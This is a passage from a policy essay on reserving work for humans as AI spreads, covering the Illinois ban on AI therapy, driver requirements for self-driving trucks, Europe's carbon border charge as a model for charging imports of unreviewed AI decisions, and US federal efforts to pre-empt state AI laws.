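Supporters of the ban reply that a chatbot isn't an acceptable answer to a shortage of therapists. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws, says that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but calls it a "privileged position" to offer a bot to people with serious mental illness. This is a good reason to spend more on therapists, but a weaker reason to ban a tested chatbot before those therapists are available.

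Illinois also had an economic motive. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, says in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the law protects patients and the jobs of thousands of providers. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, objects to combining these aims. The aims would also conflict if a chatbot turned out to be as safe as a therapist, because protecting patients would favor allowing it while protecting jobs would favor keeping the ban.

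Keeping human drivers could lead to more deaths if self-driving trucks are safer. Waymo reported in 2025 that its robotaxis had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Those were cars, mostly on city streets, and a loaded truck on a motorway takes much longer to stop. The robotaxi record is a reason to test trucks, which California now allows, but it isn't enough to estimate how many deaths a driver requirement would cause or prevent.

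### Keeping people in practice

The best reply to these objections is that a reserve preserves skills and working alternatives. People who rely on AI can lose the ability to work without it. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of unassisted colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent afterwards. A loss of skill is a plausible explanation, though something else may have changed over the same months. Education Week's *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026) reports that Gates cites a 2025 study associating heavier AI use with less critical thinking, especially among younger people. That association is weaker evidence, because people who think less critically may choose to use AI more.

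Suppose it costs a country $10 million a year to keep enough truck drivers in work to move essential goods. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a software fault stops every driverless truck, and the drivers would then prevent $2 billion of losses, keeping them in work prevents an average of $20 million of losses a year. They are also the people who could say what a driverless truck is doing wrong.

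A reserve also keeps some firms with human workers in business, so a later tax or purchasing rule could help them expand. India can still expand handweaving because 3.5 million people work in it.

However, this argument rarely justifies reserving a whole occupation. An autopilot handles most of each airline flight, and pilots stay in practice by flying manually some of the time and training in simulators. A country could keep a tenth of its truck routes for human drivers, or require therapists in training to work without AI. A small reserve would cost much less and lose less of the safety benefit, but it would save far fewer jobs.

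### Sharp lines and close substitutes

| | What the law reserves | How clear the line is | Closest lawful substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian handlooms | Listed cloth | Clear at the loom, much less clear in a shop | Similar power-loom cloth that isn't on the list |
| Illinois therapy | Services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | Vague, especially for emotional support | Self-care apps, companions and general chatbots |
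| California trucks | The driver's seat during the first test phase | Clear for presence, unclear for control | A driverless truck with a later-phase permit |

A clear line makes cheating easier to catch, but customers can still buy a lawful substitute, and they will if it saves them more than they lose by using it. If a handwoven towel costs 200 rupees and a machine-made near copy costs 120, a buyer will switch unless the handwoven one is worth at least 80 rupees more to them. As machines get cheaper, the saving grows and the reserved trade loses more customers, even if everyone obeys the law.

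Freight customers lose nothing by switching to driverless trucks, because the goods are the same whichever truck brings them. If a law requiring drivers has even a small exemption, the exempt trucks could therefore take most of the market. Therapy clients vary more in how much they would lose by switching to an app. Someone with severe depression may get much less from a self-care app than from a therapist, while someone who wants to talk through a bad week may hardly notice the difference. The Illinois law therefore probably protects therapists more in serious cases than in mild ones.

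Of the jobs Gates names, jury service would be the easiest to reserve. A court knows who its jurors are, and a defendant can't get a binding verdict anywhere else. A juror's judgment could still be nominal, because they could describe the evidence to a chatbot at home and vote as it suggested. Childcare would be harder to reserve. An inspector can count the adults in a nursery, but a company could sell parents a talking robot as a toy, and some parents would leave it to watch the child.

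## Competitors outside the rule: pre-emption, relocation and border charges

Mandates, taxes and laws that reserve work for people apply only to firms within a government's jurisdiction. A firm in another state or country may be free to sell unreviewed work to the same customers.

In the three-type model, real oversight lowered a firm's growth by 6 percentage points a year. Foreign firms that delegate everything and pay no charge would therefore grow 6 points faster than home firms with real reviewers. Assume the rule works perfectly at home, so that every home firm has real reviewers, and that home firms start with 80 percent of the market. The foreign firms' share would still rise from 20 percent to 31 percent in ten years and to half in 23.

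Home firms that already had reviewers gain an advantage only over other home firms. They were 6 points behind the foreign firms before the rule and still are. If inspections and record-keeping set them back another point, the gap grows to 7. A strict rule can therefore shrink the firms it is meant to protect.

Firms can also avoid a rule by moving. If a freight firm handles 1,000 jobs a year and spends $10 reviewing each to comply, relocating its dispatch office for $15,000 to avoid the reviews would pay for itself in 18 months. Trucks serving California still have to drive on its roads, but a company can screen job applications from almost anywhere. Competitors outside the rule may also be domestic, like the self-insured health plans that state insurance laws don't cover.

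### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU has faced a similar problem in climate policy. Since 2005, its Emissions Trading System (ETS) has required power stations and heavy industry to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, while many producers elsewhere pay nothing to emit. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the danger as carbon leakage, in which production moves to countries with weaker climate policies or dirtier imports replace European goods.

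Findings differ on how much leakage the ETS caused. Delivorias (2026), in *CBAM extension to downstream products*, cites a 2023 European Central Bank analysis that found substantial evidence that companies were shifting their most polluting activities outside the EU. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined trade flows and found no evidence of leakage in European manufacturing. One likely reason they found none is that the EU gave heavy industry many of its allowances for free, so firms had less to gain by leaving. The EU is now phasing out those free allowances and introducing a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM).

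The charge covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and an allowance costs €75. A European steelmaker with no free allowances pays €150. An importer of the same steel has to buy certificates for two tonnes at the same price, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, so the total carbon cost is the same wherever the steel is made.

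Until the end of 2025, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) only required importers to report emissions. Since January 2026 they have owed a charge on their imports, but it isn't due yet. S&P Global put the price for the first quarter at about €75 a tonne. Importers can start buying certificates in February 2027, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026). They must hand in the certificates for 2026 by September 30, 2027, and face a penalty of €100 for each tonne they fail to cover, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM First Release of CBAM Certificate Price*.

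The first bills will be small, because importers get a deduction that matches the allowances European producers still receive free. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, the deduction covers 97.5 percent of a benchmark in 2026 and ends in 2034. If the benchmark for this steel were two tonnes, the importer would owe €3.75 per tonne of steel for 2026 instead of €150. With charges this small, it is too early to tell whether they keep production in Europe.

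### How exporters can pay less without polluting less

Suppose a foreign steelmaker has two plants that each produce a million tonnes a year. The clean plant emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the dirty one emits 2. The company used to send Europe half a million tonnes from each. If it instead sends Europe all of the clean plant's steel and sells the dirty plant's steel elsewhere, the full charge on its exports falls from about €94 million to €37.5 million. The company can do this while declaring its emissions accurately, and its total emissions stay at 2.5 million tonnes.

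This practice is called resource shuffling. Default values, the emission figures importers use when they don't declare actual emissions, could be set to discourage it, and Delivorias notes that an EU advisory committee has asked for this. If Europe charged all steel from a country according to the national average emissions, the company would gain nothing by switching plants, but clean plants would no longer be rewarded with a lower charge.

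The Commission's proposal deals more directly with false declarations by letting authorities demand evidence that imported goods came from the plant named on the declaration. It would also treat artificial changes to a supply chain as circumvention if they were made to get a lower default value.

A charge on steel also gives companies that use steel a reason to leave. If a European washing machine contains 50 kilograms of the steel described above, the full carbon price adds €7.50 to its cost, while a foreign machine is imported without a charge. The Commission therefore wants to extend the charge to another 180 products made largely of steel or aluminium.

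A charge on imports doesn't help European steelmakers compete abroad. EUROMETAL's *EU moves to strengthen CBAM with downstream coverage and anti-circumvention rules* describes a proposed fund that would repay exporters part of their carbon costs if they could show they were cutting emissions.

### Charging imports for unsupervised AI

A government could put a similar charge on foreign firms that sell AI decisions no human has reviewed, but it would first have to identify those firms.

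An inspector can estimate a steel plant's emissions from its furnaces, fuel and electricity use, but human oversight leaves hardly any evidence in the service being sold. Any record of that oversight is on the seller's computers, possibly in a country that won't let foreign inspectors see it.

Foreign firms would therefore have a strong reason to pretend to oversee. With the three-type model's fine of 50 points, inspectors had to catch 10 percent of nominal overseers a year. A government may struggle to collect that much from a company with no local property. If it could collect only 10 points, it would have to catch half of the nominal overseers a year.

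Default values might transfer to AI better than measurement does. A government could assume that nobody had reviewed an imported decision unless the seller let inspectors plant errors among its cases to test whether reviewers caught them. Sellers would then have to prove that people reviewed their decisions, and those that refused the test would pay the charge.

Firms could also shuffle their reviewers. A screening company with 100 reviewers might assign all of them to European applications and leave everyone else's to software. With carbon, shuffling defeats the purpose because a tonne of emissions warms Europe by the same amount wherever it is emitted. With human review, shuffling may be acceptable to Europe, since European applicants get a careful reader. But it wouldn't increase the number of decisions that people control worldwide.

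Physical goods would be harder still. An imported shirt may come from a factory where AI does all the hiring and scheduling, and AI may become as widespread as electricity. The European Commission didn't consider extending the carbon charge to everything made with electricity, because nearly all goods use it and nobody could work out how much of the emissions from generating it to attribute to each one.

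A narrower charge could focus on the services whose providers are most likely to relocate. When the Commission chose products for the carbon charge, it considered how heavily countries trade them and how large the carbon cost is relative to the value the producer adds. If the same measures were applied with the cost of oversight in place of the carbon cost, online screening services would rank near the top and hospital care near the bottom.

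### Binding everyone who sells in the market

A government can require the same oversight from every seller in its market instead of charging imports. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. The Act's duties for hiring tools, which take effect in December 2027, will apply to both American and European developers.

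This approach doesn't require anyone to calculate a charge. It also lets a government threaten to exclude a firm from its market, and exclusion may cost the firm more than any fine the government could collect from abroad. Enforcement should be easiest where a local business uses the foreign system. A German bank that buys credit scores from another country still has a license, an office and lending records in Germany, so regulators can hold the bank responsible for how it uses the scores.

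Enforcement is harder when customers deal directly with a foreign website. A rule based on where customers live also lets firms reassign their reviewers.

### Washington's attempt to override state laws

Governments also compete, because they want the investment and tax revenue that AI companies bring. President Trump cited competition between countries as a reason to oppose state regulation in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order he signed on December 11. The order argues that 50 sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that American firms must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win an international race.

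Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

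An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but it can make states more cautious. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warned that fear of a federal challenge might lead states to weaken or abandon laws requiring clinicians to review AI denials. Several states still passed such laws in 2026. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before but had moved towards narrower ones.

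Colorado did retreat from its 2024 law on high-risk AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Industry had been fighting the law since 2024, so the federal lawsuit may not have been decisive.

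The replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, lets people ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* That wording could weaken the right as delegation spreads, because a firm whose competitors have all dismissed their reviewers can argue that keeping its own is no longer commercially reasonable.

Federal officials kept pressing to override state AI laws in 2026. In a March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states shouldn't regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they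 conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power.

Congress has moved towards a narrower approach. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI but left states free to regulate its use (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train the largest models. It would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan announced a change that would make the federal law a floor, so that state laws could stand if they protected people more.

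The FRONTIER Act isn't law, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Both versions of the bill would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, so most state requirements that insurers and employers keep human reviewers should survive. States' conditions on their own purchases look even safer, because the bill would protect them and Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on government purchasing.

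A federal law could also extend human oversight. If Congress required real human review of every insurance denial, the rule could cover insurers in all 50 states and the self-insured plans that states can't regulate. A weak federal rule that blocked stronger state rules would reduce that oversight.

### Whether regulation drives investment away

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It measures the effect on the federal budget, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular rule prevents enough harm to patients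 or job applicants to justify its cost, and it isn't evidence that companies leave states that regulate them.

A company's threat to leave a state is more believable under some rules than others. Suppose a review requirement costs an insurer $5 million a year in a state where it earns $40 million before that cost. The insurer will complain but stay, because leaving would mean losing those customers and the remaining $35 million. But a company planning a data center can build it in the next state and still serve the same customers. States therefore risk losing more business by regulating how companies build AI than by regulating how employers and insurers use it.

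Fear of losing investment can shape policy even if few companies would move. ABC News reports that governors vetoed or otherwise blocked broader AI bills because they thought the bills would hold back the industry. A governor who misjudges the risk may never find out, because nobody can observe how much investment would have left if a blocked bill had passed.

### Do governments have to agree?

Governments that regulate delegation may face the same problem as freight firms that pledge to keep their reviewers. A country that makes delegation expensive could lose business to countries that don't, which would give its leaders a reason to weaken the policy. Preventing that would take an agreement among governments. The countries that stayed out might gain the most, like the firms outside the five-of-ten agreement in the layoff model.

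One reply is that a few governments are easier to coordinate than thousands of firms. Among 20 governments, 190 pairs might need to check on each other, compared with about 12.5 million pairs among 5,000 firms. Governments can also survive pressure for longer. A freight firm that loses $2 on every job soon closes, but a country with slower growth can wait years for others to join it. A government can also tax or exclude products from countries that refuse to join, which a freight firm cannot do to its rivals.

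The carbon charge may encourage other countries to charge for carbon too, without a treaty. If Europe charges €150 on imported steel, a foreign government can charge its own steelmakers €150 and keep the money, and the steelmakers will pay no more on their sales to Europe than before. A similar arrangement for AI would let a foreign firm skip European inspections if its own government ran equally strict ones.

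However, each refusal matters more when there are only a few governments. If one of 5,000 firms refuses, the others may hardly notice at first, but if either the United States or China refuses, much of the world's AI industry stays outside the rule. The White House describes AI as "a race with adversaries for supremacy". A government that believes this probably won't slow its companies down just for better access to a foreign market.

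Governments can also weaken the rule after agreeing to it. Several EU members have called for a looser ETS to make their industries more competitive. S&P Global reports that the price of allowances then fell by almost €30 a tonne in early 2026. The border charge follows that price, so it will fall too if the EU makes carbon cheaper at home. The Commission has also proposed a power to suspend the charge on a product if the charge causes serious harm to the EU market. According to Delivorias, companies investing in clean steel and hydrogen objected that this would make their investments riskier.

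How much international agreement a policy needs depends on the work it covers. A government can require doctors to review its residents' insurance claims without consulting other countries. It needs their agreement mainly for services that companies can supply from anywhere and for rules on developing AI. Smith suggests that the new Congress could bring the United States closer to Europe on AI policy. If both required the same oversight, few large AI companies could afford to give up both markets.
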